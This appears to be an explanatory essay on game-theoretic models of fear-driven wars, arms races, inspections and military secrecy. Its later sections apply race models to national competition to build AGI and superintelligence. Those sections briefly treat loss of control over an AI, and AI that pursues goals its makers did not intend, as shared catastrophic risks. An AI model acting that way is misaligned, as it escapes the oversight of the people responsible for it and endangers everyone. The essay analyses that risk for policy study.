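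The line stops rising when a government exactly on it would be willing to wait. That government thinks its rival's estimate is equally likely to be above or below its own, so it sees a 50% chance of being attacked. It can expect half of V plus half of S if it waits, and half of F plus half of W if it attacks. These are equal when V = F + W − S, which gives the formula. With h at 0.6, the line stops at 1.2, so two governments that estimate the value of peace at 1 are below it and both attack. With h at 0.4, it stops at 0.8 and they can both wait. Smaller errors make the line rise in smaller steps, but it stops in the same place.

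Both governments are sure that peace is worth at least 0.6, but they are unsure what each thinks the other thinks. A government with an estimate of 1 knows that its rival's estimate is at least 0.98. But a rival with an estimate of 0.98 can be sure only that the first government's estimate is at least 0.96. Each further layer lowers the minimum by another 0.02, so after about 20 layers an estimate below 0.6 can no longer be ruled out. Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, describe the same structure in a game where two countries are unsure whether military technology favours attack or defence. They treat the layers as a metaphor for leaders' deep suspicions about how others see them, and do not suppose that leaders reason through so many.

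Economists call a game with this kind of private error about shared conditions a global game. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced the method in 1993. When the two sides are in the same position, the risk-dominant choice is the one that does better against a rival who is equally likely to wait or attack. Peace is possible under strategic risk only if waiting is risk-dominant.

Acharya and Ramsay point out that the even odds depend on both sides making the same kind of errors. If governments tend to assume that their rivals are more pessimistic than they are themselves, peace is harder to keep. With Schelling's payoffs, if a government at the threshold for attacking saw a 70% chance of attack instead of 50%, h would have to be below 0.3 to pass the test. Passing doesn't guarantee peace either, because both sides attacking is always an equilibrium of Chassang and Padró i Miquel's game.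 Two governments that each expect an attack will still fight.

### Weapons, unequal strength and outside help

With common knowledge, more destructive weapons always make peace easier to keep, because they reduce a surprise attacker's payoff. Under strategic risk, they can make peace harder to keep if they hurt the victim of a surprise attack much more than anyone else. The invented payoffs below show how this could happen when V is 10.

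| Weapons on both sides | F | W | S | F + W − S | Is peace possible under strategic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spears | 6 | 3 | 1 | 8 | Yes |
| Automatic rifles | 5 | 2 | −4 | 11 | No |
| Large nuclear forces | −90 | −95 | −100 | −85 | Yes |

Rifles make every kind of war worse than spears did, but they make being caught off guard so much worse that neither side can risk waiting. Nuclear war is so bad for everyone that striking first achieves little. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest this difference could explain why nuclear weapons seem to have helped keep the United States and the Soviet Union from fighting each other directly, while semi-automatic weapons have fuelled civil wars in Africa.

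Their result about very destructive weapons depends on the assumption that W − S is smallest when both sides have enormous arsenals. The assumption fails for Wohlstetter's ten obsolete bombers, because their owner would have a strong reason to use them before they were destroyed. The result is therefore better evidence for the value of a secure second strike than for the value of nuclear weapons in general.

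Unequal strength can also help. When the sides differ, each must value peace above its own F, and the condition becomes

(V − F₁) × (V − F₂) > (W₁ − S₁) × (W₂ − S₂)

Suppose V is 10 and two equal rivals each have F = 7, W = 4 and S = 0. The left side of the inequality is 9 and the right side is 16, so they fight. Now suppose one rival becomes much stronger, with F = 9, W = 8.5 and S = 8, while the other has F = 1, W = 0.5 and S = 0. The left side is still 9, but the right side falls to 0.25, and peace is possible. The stronger rival would win even if it were attacked first, and the weaker one would lose even if it struck first, so neither has much reason to hurry. An outsider who armed the weaker rival until the two were equal could start a war. But the weaker rival needs enough arms to make an attack on it unprofitable, because if the stronger rival's F rose to 11, it would attack out of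 greed.

Outsiders may instead promise to stop a war once it has begun. With common knowledge, this promise makes peace harder to keep unless they can step in immediately, because the prospect of a long and painful war deters attack. In that case, outsiders who can only arrive late would do better to commit to staying out. Under strategic risk, the promise also limits how much the victim of a surprise attack can lose, which makes it safer to wait. Chassang and Padró i Miquel find that even late intervention helps if the attacker's early advantage keeps growing during the war, but only early intervention helps if victims can recover and retaliate effectively.

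Missile defence involves a similar trade-off. *Defensive Weapons and Defensive Alliances* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2008) examines what happens when one of two equal rivals acquires a defensive shield, as the United States began to do in 2002. The shield reduces its owner's fear of a surprise attack, but it also protects against retaliation, which makes attacking more tempting. The temptation outweighs the reduced fear when governments care enough about the future, unless the shield is far more useful against a surprise attack than in other kinds of war. An ally who promises to fight only if its partner is attacked first avoids this problem, because the promise doesn't protect an aggressor, but this works only if the ally can tell who attacked first.

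### How a few aggressive governments can frighten the rest

The governments in these examples are unsure about conditions that affect them both. Fear can also spread when each government knows its own situation perfectly but does not know the other's motives. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, study two countries that must decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Nearly every government would like neither side to build, but would rather build than be the only one without the weapons. A small share are aggressive and will build whatever they expect the other side to do.

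Suppose that being the only side without the weapons costs 10 and being the only side with them is worth 0.4. Building costs something between 0 and 8, with every value equally likely, and each government knows only its own cost. Those with costs below 0.4, which are 5% of the total, will always build. Everyone else therefore faces at least a 5% chance of losing 10. At that level of risk, building is worthwhile for any government with a cost below 0.88:

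95% × 0.4 + 5% × 10 = 0.88

That covers 11% of governments. But if 11% will build, the risk is higher than it first appeared, so 18% should build. The share then rises to 27%, 37%, 50%, 65%, 82% and finally 100%, even though every government, including the most aggressive, would have been better off if nobody had built.

Fear can spread this far only if there are enough governments at each level of reluctance to pass it on. Baliga and Sjöström's condition is that, for every cost level, the share of governments with costs of building weapons below that level, multiplied by the loss from being left behind, must be at least as large as the level itself. Suppose that 5% of governments are still aggressive but all the others have costs of at least 4. A 5% risk is not nearly enough to make any of the others build weapons, so the fear doesn't spread. The outcome depends more on how many governments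 are almost aggressive, which would be very hard to measure, than on how many are aggressive.

The spiral also requires both governments to fear each other. If everyone knew one government's cost, and it was not very low, there would be an equilibrium in which that government and any rival that was not truly aggressive both held back. A government that can prove its reluctance may therefore be able to stop the spiral without learning anything about its rival.

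### When talk can stop the spiral

Talking can help, even though every government in this game wants its rival not to build, whatever it plans to do itself. If they all claimed to be peaceful, nobody would learn anything, but Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which some governments choose to sound aggressive. Each side calls itself a hawk or a dove before deciding whether to build.

Most governments have high costs of building weapons, so they say "dove" and mean it. The most aggressive ones also say "dove", because they hope to catch their rivals unarmed. Governments with fairly low costs say "hawk". If both sides say "hawk", neither builds, because each has shown that it is not one of the most aggressive. If one says "hawk" and the other says "dove", both build. If both say "dove", only the insincere ones build.

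If a government with fairly low arming costs called itself a dove, it would have to build weapons against everyone or risk being exploited by an insincere dove. If it says "hawk", it ends up in more arms races but always knows what its rival will do. Its honesty also helps sincere doves, because the governments that would have spread fear have identified themselves. Two doves can then trust each other as long as insincere ones are rare. If truly aggressive governments are rare enough, talking reduces the chance of an arms race from 100% to nearly zero.

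Sincere doves will still sometimes be deceived. Baliga and Sjöström cite, for example, Britain's 1935 naval agreement with Hitler, which limited the German fleet to 35% of the size of the British one. Hitler did not intend to keep the agreement, but British leaders, who knew that his strength was hard to assess, thought that trusting him was worth the risk.

The result is less encouraging for first strikes than for arms races. Baliga and Sjöström warn that it does not apply to a decision to start a war if striking first brings a large advantage, because a government may then want to attack even if it is sure its rival will wait. They also note that talk cannot solve the problem if the danger comes from faulty warning systems.

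Talk may also fail when both sides are unsure about the same facts. In Acharya and Ramsay's game, letting one country speak does not affect whether the two cooperate if it has a limited number of messages to choose from. Letting both speak can fail too. They compare their game to the period before the First World War, when governments were unsure how much military technology favoured attack. A government that is unsure about this cannot settle the question for its rival, even if it can explain its own motives.

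### How a peaceful state can show that it is peaceful

A government may be more convincing if it does something that an aggressive one would not want to do. The political scientist Andrew Kydd modelled this in his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, where trust means the probability that the other side is peaceful. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out a version with these payoffs:

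| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Peaceful state cooperates** | 2 | −1 |
| **Peaceful state defects** | 1 | 0 |
| **Hostile state cooperates** | 1 | −1 |
| **Hostile state defects** | 2 | 0 |

If the two states meet only once, a peaceful one should cooperate only if its trust is above 50%. Kydd's solution is to add an earlier round with lower stakes. Suppose trust is only 20% and the first round has half the stakes of the second. Peaceful states cooperate in the first round and hostile ones defect, and if both states cooperate, they trust each other in the second. A peaceful state that cooperates in the first round has a 20% chance of gaining 1 now and 2 later, and an 80% chance of losing 0.5, so it can expect 0.2. If it defects, it can expect only 0.1. A hostile state can expect 0.2 from defecting and 0.1 from cooperating, because it gives up more by missing the chance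 to exploit its rival straight away. Since each kind of state does best by acting this way, the first round reveals which kind it is.

The stakes of the first round must be neither too low nor too high. With these payoffs, a hostile state would cooperate to deceive its rival if the first round had less than 40% of the stakes of the second, and a peaceful state would not risk cooperating if it had more than about 67%. Political scientists known as offensive realists, who think that states must assume the worst about each other, argue that real gestures are almost always too small or too risky. Kydd proved that there is always a level of stakes that works, "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with", but the range can be very narrow. If trust is 5%, the first round must have between 10% and 11.1% of the stakes of the second, and two distrustful governments would struggle to judge that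 so precisely. When Yoder and Haynes tested the model in a laboratory, people cooperated less than it predicts.

Kydd applied his theory to the end of the Cold War, when Mikhail Gorbachev took a series of steps, many of them unilateral, to withdraw Soviet power from Europe. Kydd argued that these steps eventually reassured even very suspicious observers because an expansionist leader would not have taken them. Gorbachev could make such concessions while keeping a nuclear force that protected his country if he turned out to be wrong. A state whose forces might not survive a first strike can safely make fewer concessions.

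### How much depends on simultaneous choice and the lack of bargaining

In the games of Chassang and Padró i Miquel and of Baliga and Sjöström, each side acts without seeing what the other is about to do. If they moved in turn and a decision to wait were final, the first could wait, and the second could see this and wait too. But a government that holds back at noon can still attack at one o'clock, so its restraint so far gives its rival only limited reassurance.

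The advantage of striking first depends on whether the rival could see the attack coming in time to respond. If it always could, a surprise attacker would do no better than in a war that both sides started at once, and its victim would do no worse. F, W and S would then be equal, and the condition for peace under strategic risk would become V > W, meaning that peace would only have to be better than war. The assumption of simultaneous choice is therefore reasonable for fast or well-hidden attacks, but makes the danger look too great when preparations are slow and visible.

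The results also depend on private estimates being precise relative to public information. Baliga and Sjöström cite later work on global games showing that a sufficiently precise public signal can make the peaceful equilibrium possible again. Two governments that both know peace is valuable may still fight, but they are safer when both can see the same evidence.

The threat of future retaliation can also restrain an arms race. *Arms Races and War* (Balsgaard, 2016) analyzes a repeated version of Baliga and Sjöström's game and finds that states may hold back for fear of provoking their rivals into building arms. It also finds that cooperation can become less likely when more states never build, whatever others do, because an aggressive state is then less likely to face a response. This restraint depends on the victim's ability to respond later, which a decisive first strike would remove.

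Chassang and Padró i Miquel deliberately left bargaining out of their model. In theories of war that include it, rivals can often avoid fighting by dividing what they dispute. This would help when one side is greedy. In the earlier example of unequal strength, the stronger side attacked once its F reached 11. If the weaker side could reliably transfer 2 of its 10 to the stronger side, peace would be worth 12 to the stronger side and 8 to the weaker, and the condition for peace would hold again.

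A transfer would not help two equally frightened rivals. With h at 0.6, each needs peace to be worth more than 1.2, but they have only 2 to share. No division gives both enough, and giving one side more leaves the other with even less reason to wait. A first-strike advantage may also make war unavoidable if one side can attack before the treaty is signed, as *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) points out. Baliga and Sjöström conclude that rivals generally cannot escape this trap without a binding agreement. Such rivals may do best to negotiate over the first-strike advantage itself. Reducing h from 0.6 to 0.4 would make peace possible without a transfer.

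## Does hiding preparations invite attack or prevent it?

Even when no attack is imminent, a rival that may be secretly building weapons can give others a motive for a preventive attack. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from decisions to invest in weapons, rather than from one state's economy outgrowing another's, which is the usual explanation for preventive wars. This matters because a government can deter a rival from starting a weapons programme by threatening to attack if it does, whereas it cannot deter economic growth. Debs and Monteiro show that this threat keeps the peace if the government can always see what the rival has decided.

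Secrecy makes the threat of attack less effective at deterring a state from arming. A state that can arm unnoticed may be tempted to finish its weapons and reveal them once attacking it has become too dangerous. Its rival knows this, so finding no sign of weapons is not enough to reassure it. The rival may attack without conclusive evidence, and some of these attacks will hit states that were not arming.

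### What a clean inspection is worth

In an example with invented numbers, a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is secretly building nuclear weapons. Inspectors visit the rival and find nothing. They never accuse an innocent state, but they sometimes miss a real programme.

| Share of programmes that inspectors miss | Arming rivals with a clean report | Innocent rivals with a clean report | Chance that a rival with a clean report is arming |
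|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 80 | 7% |
| 80% | 16 | 80 | 17% |

A government considering a preventive attack should compare the critical probability with the chance that its rival is arming. If a nuclear-armed rival would do the government 100 units of harm and a war to prevent this would do 10, the critical probability is 10%. The government should therefore wait if the good inspectors give a clean report but attack if the bad inspectors do, even though five out of six rivals with a clean report from the bad inspectors are innocent. Inspectors would have to catch about 56% of programmes for a clean report to lower the chance that the rival is arming to 10%.

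### Why a cheaper war can hit more innocent states

The illustration treats the 20% as fixed, but a rival's decision to arm depends on its chance of getting away with it. Suppose the rival loses 3.5 by running a programme, gains 10 from finished weapons, and loses 5 if the government attacks. The government always attacks if inspectors find a programme.

If inspectors miss only 30% of programmes, the rival does better not to arm, even if it expects to be safe after a clean report. The government can work this out, so it has no reason to attack. If inspectors miss 80%, the rival would arm if a clean report guaranteed its safety, so the government cannot offer that guarantee. But if the government attacked after every report, the rival would gain nothing by arming, and the government would be fighting innocent states for no reason. In equilibrium, both sides therefore randomize. The rival arms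 just often enough that, after a clean report, the probability that it is arming equals the government's critical probability. The government attacks after half of all clean reports, which makes arming and not arming equally good for the rival.

| Inspectors miss 80% of programmes | War costs the government 30 | War costs the government 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical probability | 30% | 10% |
| Chance that the rival arms | 35% | 12% |
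| Chance of attack after a clean report | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of war with a rival that is arming | 21% | 7% |
| Chance of war with a rival that is not arming | 33% | 44% |

If the government would lose less from a war, it is willing to attack on weaker suspicion, but its threat is also more credible, so the rival arms less often. The total chance of war falls slightly here, but the chance of war with a rival that is not arming rises by a third. Debs and Monteiro also conclude from their own model that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against targets that are not arming.

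A credible threat of attack can also deter the rival completely. If the rival's loss from an attack were more than 22.5 instead of 5, it would never arm, even with inspections this poor, and the government would have no programme to prevent. The danger arises when a war would do the attacker little harm but would not hurt the rival enough to deter it from arming when it has a good chance of hiding its programme.

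### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro apply their argument to the American invasion of Iraq. Their paper's title echoes Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, who spoke of "known unknowns" in 2002 when a reporter asked for evidence that Iraq was willing to give terrorists weapons of mass destruction. UN inspectors returned to Iraq that November after almost four years away. They had found no stockpiles or active programmes by the time the United States invaded in March 2003, and American search teams found none afterwards.

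The theory explains how a powerful state could attack a much weaker one on such ambiguous evidence. American officials expected to win quickly, and after the attacks of 11 September 2001 they were more afraid of what terrorists might do with Iraqi weapons. Because war seemed likely to do much less harm than an armed Iraq, the critical probability was low. Inspections that left even modest doubt might not have brought suspicion below it.

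It is less clear why Iraq did so little to remove the doubt. Iraq secretly destroyed its weapons in the summer of 1991 and disbanded the programmes soon after, according to the Belfer Center's *Cheater's Dilemma*, a notice for a seminar by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer. Yet Iraqi officials kept acting as if they had something to hide, even after Saddam Hussein ordered full cooperation with inspectors in August 1995.

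One explanation is that Saddam was bluffing. When he told his inner circle that Iraq had no such weapons, he rejected a suggestion to prove this to the world because he thought the news would encourage his enemies to attack. In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues that other countries became less likely to lift sanctions whether Iraq admitted to more of what it had once possessed or kept denying it. Saddam also had trouble controlling the officials who were meant to carry out his policy. If she is right, some of the ambiguity was unintended, and a government that decides to be open may still look guilty. Iraq had also made its innocence harder to prove by destroying the weapons in secret.

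Besides providing information, inspections may make it more expensive to arm. According to a reply to Debs and Monteiro on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, their logic applied until February 2003, but inspectors make it harder to use the cheapest places to build weapons. The added expense makes a state's promise not to arm easier to believe. In the example above, a rival whose programme cost more than 7, instead of 3.5, would never arm, even if inspectors missed 80% of programmes.

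Scholars still disagree about why the United States invaded Iraq, which weakens the case as evidence for the theory. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides them into a security school, which thinks the main aim was to remove the threat from Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists, and a hegemony school, which thinks it was to preserve and extend American dominance. Debs and Monteiro's account depends on the security school being broadly right. If the hegemony school is right, even perfect inspections might not have prevented the war.

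### Why states hide their strength

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asks why states don't show their rivals everything, even when secrecy leads to war. Fighting is costly, so if two sides can divide what they are disputing, there should be some settlement that both prefer to war, and they could find it by sharing what they know about their strength. But each side has a reason to exaggerate, because it wants the best settlement it can get, and a reason to hide its capabilities, because it wants to do well if there is a war. It may also hide its willingness to fight to avoid looking like the aggressor.

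Fearon's example is the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at 50%, provided it attacked immediately. Suppose that the prize was worth 100, that each side would lose 15 by fighting, and that the Russians put their chances at 90% (these three numbers are invented). Russia would then refuse any settlement worth less than 75, and Japan would refuse any worth less than 35. Those demands add up to 110, so no division of the prize could satisfy both. If the Russians had also thought the odds were even, they too would have accepted 35, and the demands would have added up to only 70, making a deal possible.

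Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region than Russia had about Japan's, and it knew how much its own army had improved. It was also willing to compromise. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan might no longer have worked.

Sometimes a strong state goes further and pretends to be weak. In autumn 1950, China wanted to keep American forces from conquering North Korea, but it hid the army that might have deterred them. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2009) describes how more than 300,000 Chinese soldiers entered North Korea over mountain roads. They camouflaged themselves by day and stood still when aircraft passed over, and officers could shoot anyone who moved. In late November, American commanders, who estimated that they faced no more than about 70,000 Chinese troops, launched an offensive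 that the hidden army decisively defeated.

Slantchev's explanation is that a strong state wants its opponent to think it is strong during negotiations but weak if negotiations fail. Suppose that extra preparations by the opponent would cut a strong state's chance of winning from 70% to 40%, and a weak state's from 30% to 25%. If the preparations take resources worth a tenth of the prize, they are worth making only if the opponent thinks there is more than a 20% chance that it faces a strong state. A strong state may therefore make the same modest demands as a weak one. It gets less if the opponent agrees, but it is much more likely to win if the opponent refuses.

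The Chinese case is open to other readings. Some scholars think China was eager to fight, which would explain its secrecy. Others think its threats were credible and the Americans wrongly dismissed them. In either case, the Americans treated the lack of visible preparations as evidence that China would stay out. Secrecy led them to advance by making China look weaker than it was, whereas in Iraq it helped make a weak state look dangerous.

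### When a secret is worth revealing

Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, use the term "clandestine capabilities" for weapons and techniques that depend on secrecy. A method of jamming the enemy's missiles, for example, may stop working once the enemy learns about it, while a new tank would still work. Clandestine capabilities cannot deter an enemy who doesn't know about them, but revealing them may allow the enemy to counter them. In the 1960s, the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. After a spy ring told the Soviets, they took countermeasures, and the Americans needed years to recover some of the tracking ability they had lost.

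Green and Long suggest that a state deciding whether to reveal a military capability ask how hard it would be to replace and how easily the enemy could respond. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a programme in the early 1980s called CANOPY WING to disrupt Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. There was a strong case for hiding it, because it would have been hard to replace and the Soviets could fairly easily have fixed the weaknesses it exploited. In 1983, the United States revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence communications, which exposed Soviet lies about shooting down a Korean airliner. It had other ways to listen, and changing the communications would have been expensive for the slow-moving Soviet bureaucracy.

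Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, find the same pattern in Cold War efforts to track submarines. They argue that long peacetime competition gives states more reason to reveal secrets than earlier scholars recognised, because states have more time to benefit politically. A state can also show what a weapon does without explaining how it works. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviets know the technology was real while feeding them false details. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, adds that an extremely secret weapon may perform badly if its users never practise with it under realistic conditions.

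A secret way to cut an enemy off from its own nuclear forces would be most useful in a first strike, and it is also the kind of capability a state is least likely to reveal. A government can therefore see everything its rival is willing to show and still have good reason to worry about what its rival is hiding.

### When doubt protects the target

Hiding preparations can make both sides safer. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, Baliga and Sjöström (2008) model a big power with advanced weapons and a small power that may be trying to acquire them. Inspections in the model cost little and are always accurate, yet the big power can still be better off without them.

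Some big powers are opportunists, which would attack an unarmed small power but would attack an armed one only if they thought its leader was especially dangerous. If inspections reveal everything, opportunists know when a small power is unarmed and can attack it, so it always tries to arm. If it can refuse inspections, some opportunists will hold back in case it has weapons, so it has less need to build them. Baliga and Sjöström call this "deterrence by doubt". It can work only if some small powers do arm and conceal it, since otherwise opportunists would have no reason to suspect that a small power refusing inspections was armed.

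In the model, an armed state may hide its weapons, even though revealing them could deter an attack, because the big power fears that a few leaders would share such weapons with terrorists. Those leaders value the weapons most, so they would be the most eager to protect them by revealing them. A state that reveals its weapons may therefore seem to have such a leader and provoke the attack it hoped to prevent. A North Korean vice minister once gave visiting American scientists a similar reason for staying vague. He said the United States might act if they reported that his country had nuclear weapons.

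Whether the big power gains from this doubt depends on how costly it is to arm, relative to the chance of success and the value of the weapons:

| Cost of arming | What the small power does | What suits the big power |
|---|---|---|
| High | Would not arm even if inspections revealed everything | It gains nothing from ambiguity |
| Intermediate | Arms much less often if it can hide | Ambiguity is better, whatever its motives |
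| Low | Will very probably arm either way | At least some opportunists prefer inspections |

Hiding its preparations can protect or endanger the small power, however much arming costs. When it is unarmed, cautious opportunists hold back because it might be armed, but when it is armed, bolder ones may attack by mistake because they don't know about the weapons that would have deterred them.

Debs and Monteiro find that openness brings peace, while Baliga and Sjöström find that it can bring more weapons and expose the unarmed to attack. They differ mainly over how the stronger side would respond to proof that its rival was unarmed. If it wants only to stop the rival from arming, it would no longer have a reason to attack, but if it wants to attack anyway and is held back only by fear of the rival's weapons, the proof would remove that fear. Saddam may have faced both kinds of enemy at once.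 Proof that he had disarmed might have satisfied the United States, at least if the security school is right, but it might also have emboldened Iran, which had fought Iraq for most of the 1980s.

### Doubt about whether a strike would work

Secrecy can also restrain an attacker who is fairly sure that a programme exists but not that it can be destroyed. In the first illustration, war meant a loss of 10 but was certain to prevent a loss of 100. If the attack had only a 50% chance of working, the critical probability would rise from 10% to 20%, and the 17% suspicion left by the poor inspectors would no longer justify attacking. Hiding a programme's location therefore makes an attack less likely, even though hiding its existence makes one more likely, and a state often cannot do one without the other. Since inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium in 2025, Iran's enemies have been less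 sure of what it is doing and of what another strike would achieve.

This restraint is weaker if the attacker can strike repeatedly, and weaker still if it is willing to invade. The United States planned to occupy all of Iraq and search it for weapons, so it did not need to know beforehand where they were.

Doubt about a rival's future strength can also restrain attackers. Many models of preventive war assume that governments can foresee how much stronger a rival will become. *Peaceful Uncertainty* examines what happens when they must estimate this from past and present capabilities. It finds that shifts in power can still cause wars, but fewer than those models predict.

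The effect of hiding preparations can change as a weapons programme advances. Baliga and Sjöström note that a state may be vulnerable to attack when it has completed only some of the steps towards a weapon, but fairly safe once it has completed them all, if the weapon is powerful enough. Secrecy is therefore most valuable partway through, when discovery could lead to an attack that the state cannot yet deter.

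## How does this differ from standard models of arms races and first strikes?

In the fear-driven models, two sides that both prefer peace attack or arm because each is unsure what the other will do. Most standard models leave that doubt out. The rivals in them usually have the same information, and they race because winning benefits them, or attack because their weapons favour whoever moves first. The two situations can look identical from outside but need different remedies.

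### Racing because winning pays

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the American policy research organisation RAND, presents one of the simplest models of a race. Two countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper defines as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Each country chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety.

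Exactly one country develops AGI first. It receives A, and the other receives B, which is smaller but still positive because the loser can also use the technology. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added risk of misuse, of losing control of the AGI, or of war between great powers.

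A country whose rival keeps to the baseline gains by accelerating if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 30%. Accelerating raises a country's chance of winning an extra 80 by 20 percentage points, which is worth 16. If c is below 16, each country accelerates whatever it expects the other to do, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is above 16, it becomes a coordination game like the stag hunt, in which each country would rather hold back as long as the other does. Both accelerating is still an equilibrium however large c is, because a country whose rival has accelerated incurs c anyway and improves its odds by accelerating too.

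Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the risks and rewards in the same way. They conclude that cooperation becomes much more stable once both agree that the risks outweigh the advantage of being first. In the fear-driven models, this agreement may not be enough. If c is 20, a country should accelerate when it sees more than a 20% chance that its rival will. Chassang and Padró i Miquel's test for equally placed rivals is whether holding back is the better choice when the rival is as likely to accelerate as not. That requires c to be above 32, twice the original threshold. If c is between 16 and 32, two governments could both be sure that racing is a mistake and race anyway, because each judges the cost with a small private error.

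In another version of the RAND model, the race runs in rounds, each with a fixed chance that somebody builds AGI. Until then, both countries earn something from the AI they already have. Suppose c is 10, so that accelerating is worth a net 6 if AGI arrives. If the chance of AGI is 10% per round, two countries that each commit to one pace can both hold back as long as the baseline pace earns at least 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, the baseline pace has to earn at least 6 more. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain when AGI seems near. The two countries in the model agree about how near AGI is, but real governments have to guess about both their own programmes and their rival's.

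### Why knowing a rival's progress can make a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that rivals can be less safe when they know each other's capabilities than when they have to guess. In its model, teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended instead of causing a disaster.

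A team's "enmity" measures how much it minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at 0 the team doesn't care who wins. When µ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners. For two teams, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Two teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
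| Enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 1, µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the first column, the teams do not even know their own capability, and cutting safety improves their odds too little to be worth the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks. A weak team can win only if its rival is also weak, which becomes unlikely as µ grows.

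When both teams have full information, the danger depends on the gap between them. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.4, its rival could overtake it by choosing a level just below 0.1, and would gain by doing so because even a small chance of success is better than losing. To prevent this, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. Two excellent teams will run that risk if they can see that they are close. An excellent team that could not see its rival would assume it was comfortably ahead and take care.

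The bottom row of the table is an exception. When teams mind losing less and skill matters little, it can be safer for both teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

Armstrong and colleagues consider what happens when teams learn how capable their rivals are, while frightened governments need to know whether their rivals will wait. This difference explains the apparent conflict with the finding that precise public information can help frightened rivals keep the peace. An inspector who confirms that a rival has paused may also reveal that it is only a month behind, and the two facts could have opposite effects.

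Abraham and colleagues object that the 2013 model leaves out the incentives behind each side's decision to invest. It also covers only complete knowledge or complete ignorance of a capability, so it cannot show what happens when teams have rough and conflicting estimates of each other.

### When self-interest supports a pause

A race can also stop because both sides fear the technology they are racing to build. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a state would do better to join a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all economically relevant areas. In their model, a disaster can be many times worse for a state than a rival's success, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model it is never worse for a team than a hated rival's success.

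Two states each choose whether to race or pause, and a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of what it has built. A safe win is worth 1, and losing control costs C to everybody. A state whose rival is pausing should pause too if

C > (W × k × L ÷ 0.15) − 1

W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, where 1 means the winner takes everything. L is the state's chance of losing if both pause. k measures how much racing improves a state's odds against a rival that is pausing. It is 0.78 when capability largely determines who wins and 0.53 when the outcome is less predictable.

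For two equal states in a predictable, winner-takes-all race, the formula gives a threshold of about 1.6. A second formula shows when a state should pause even if its rival races:

| Cost of losing control | What two equal states do |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Each pauses only if it expects the other to |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause, whatever they expect |

Roussel and colleagues call the middle row "trust" and the top row "preemption", although no state in the model attacks another. If the outcome is less predictable, the two thresholds fall to 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that cuts corners is less sure of winning. If one state is well ahead, a fourth result, "subversion", is possible, in which the leader pauses because it expects to win anyway and the laggard races because cutting corners is its only chance of winning.

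In the middle row, the outcome depends on what each state expects of the other, and the model doesn't explain where these expectations come from. At even odds, an equal state should pause only if C is above about 2.9. When C is between 1.6 and 2.9, a moratorium would benefit both states, but a small private doubt might end it.

Roussel and colleagues leave uncertainty about who is ahead for future work, but they conjecture, in line with the 2013 result, that more of this uncertainty would make a moratorium stable in more cases. Uncertainty about how much the other government fears losing control may well make a moratorium stable in fewer cases, so uncertainty between rivals can't be called good or bad for peace in general.

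They also argue that governments are coming to see C as higher. Their evidence includes expert statements, opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. This evidence is indirect because a government can sign a declaration about catastrophic risk without deciding that the risk outweighs winning. Abraham and colleagues cite the White House's AI action plan of July 2025, which suggests the opposite by stressing the importance of national leadership in AI.

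### From racing to sabotage

In these race models, a country can speed up its own progress but cannot sabotage its rival's. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds sabotage in a sequence of games between the United States and China. The first is a one-off prisoner's dilemma. The two economies would grow fastest if both countries cooperated, but sabotage is the dominant strategy, so each sabotages the other.

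Root then adds three complications: "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might suddenly provide, repeated play, and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. Each makes competition fiercer and the situation less stable. Cooperation to prevent AGI from spreading becomes possible only when he includes risks that both countries share and that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous AI to others, and AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

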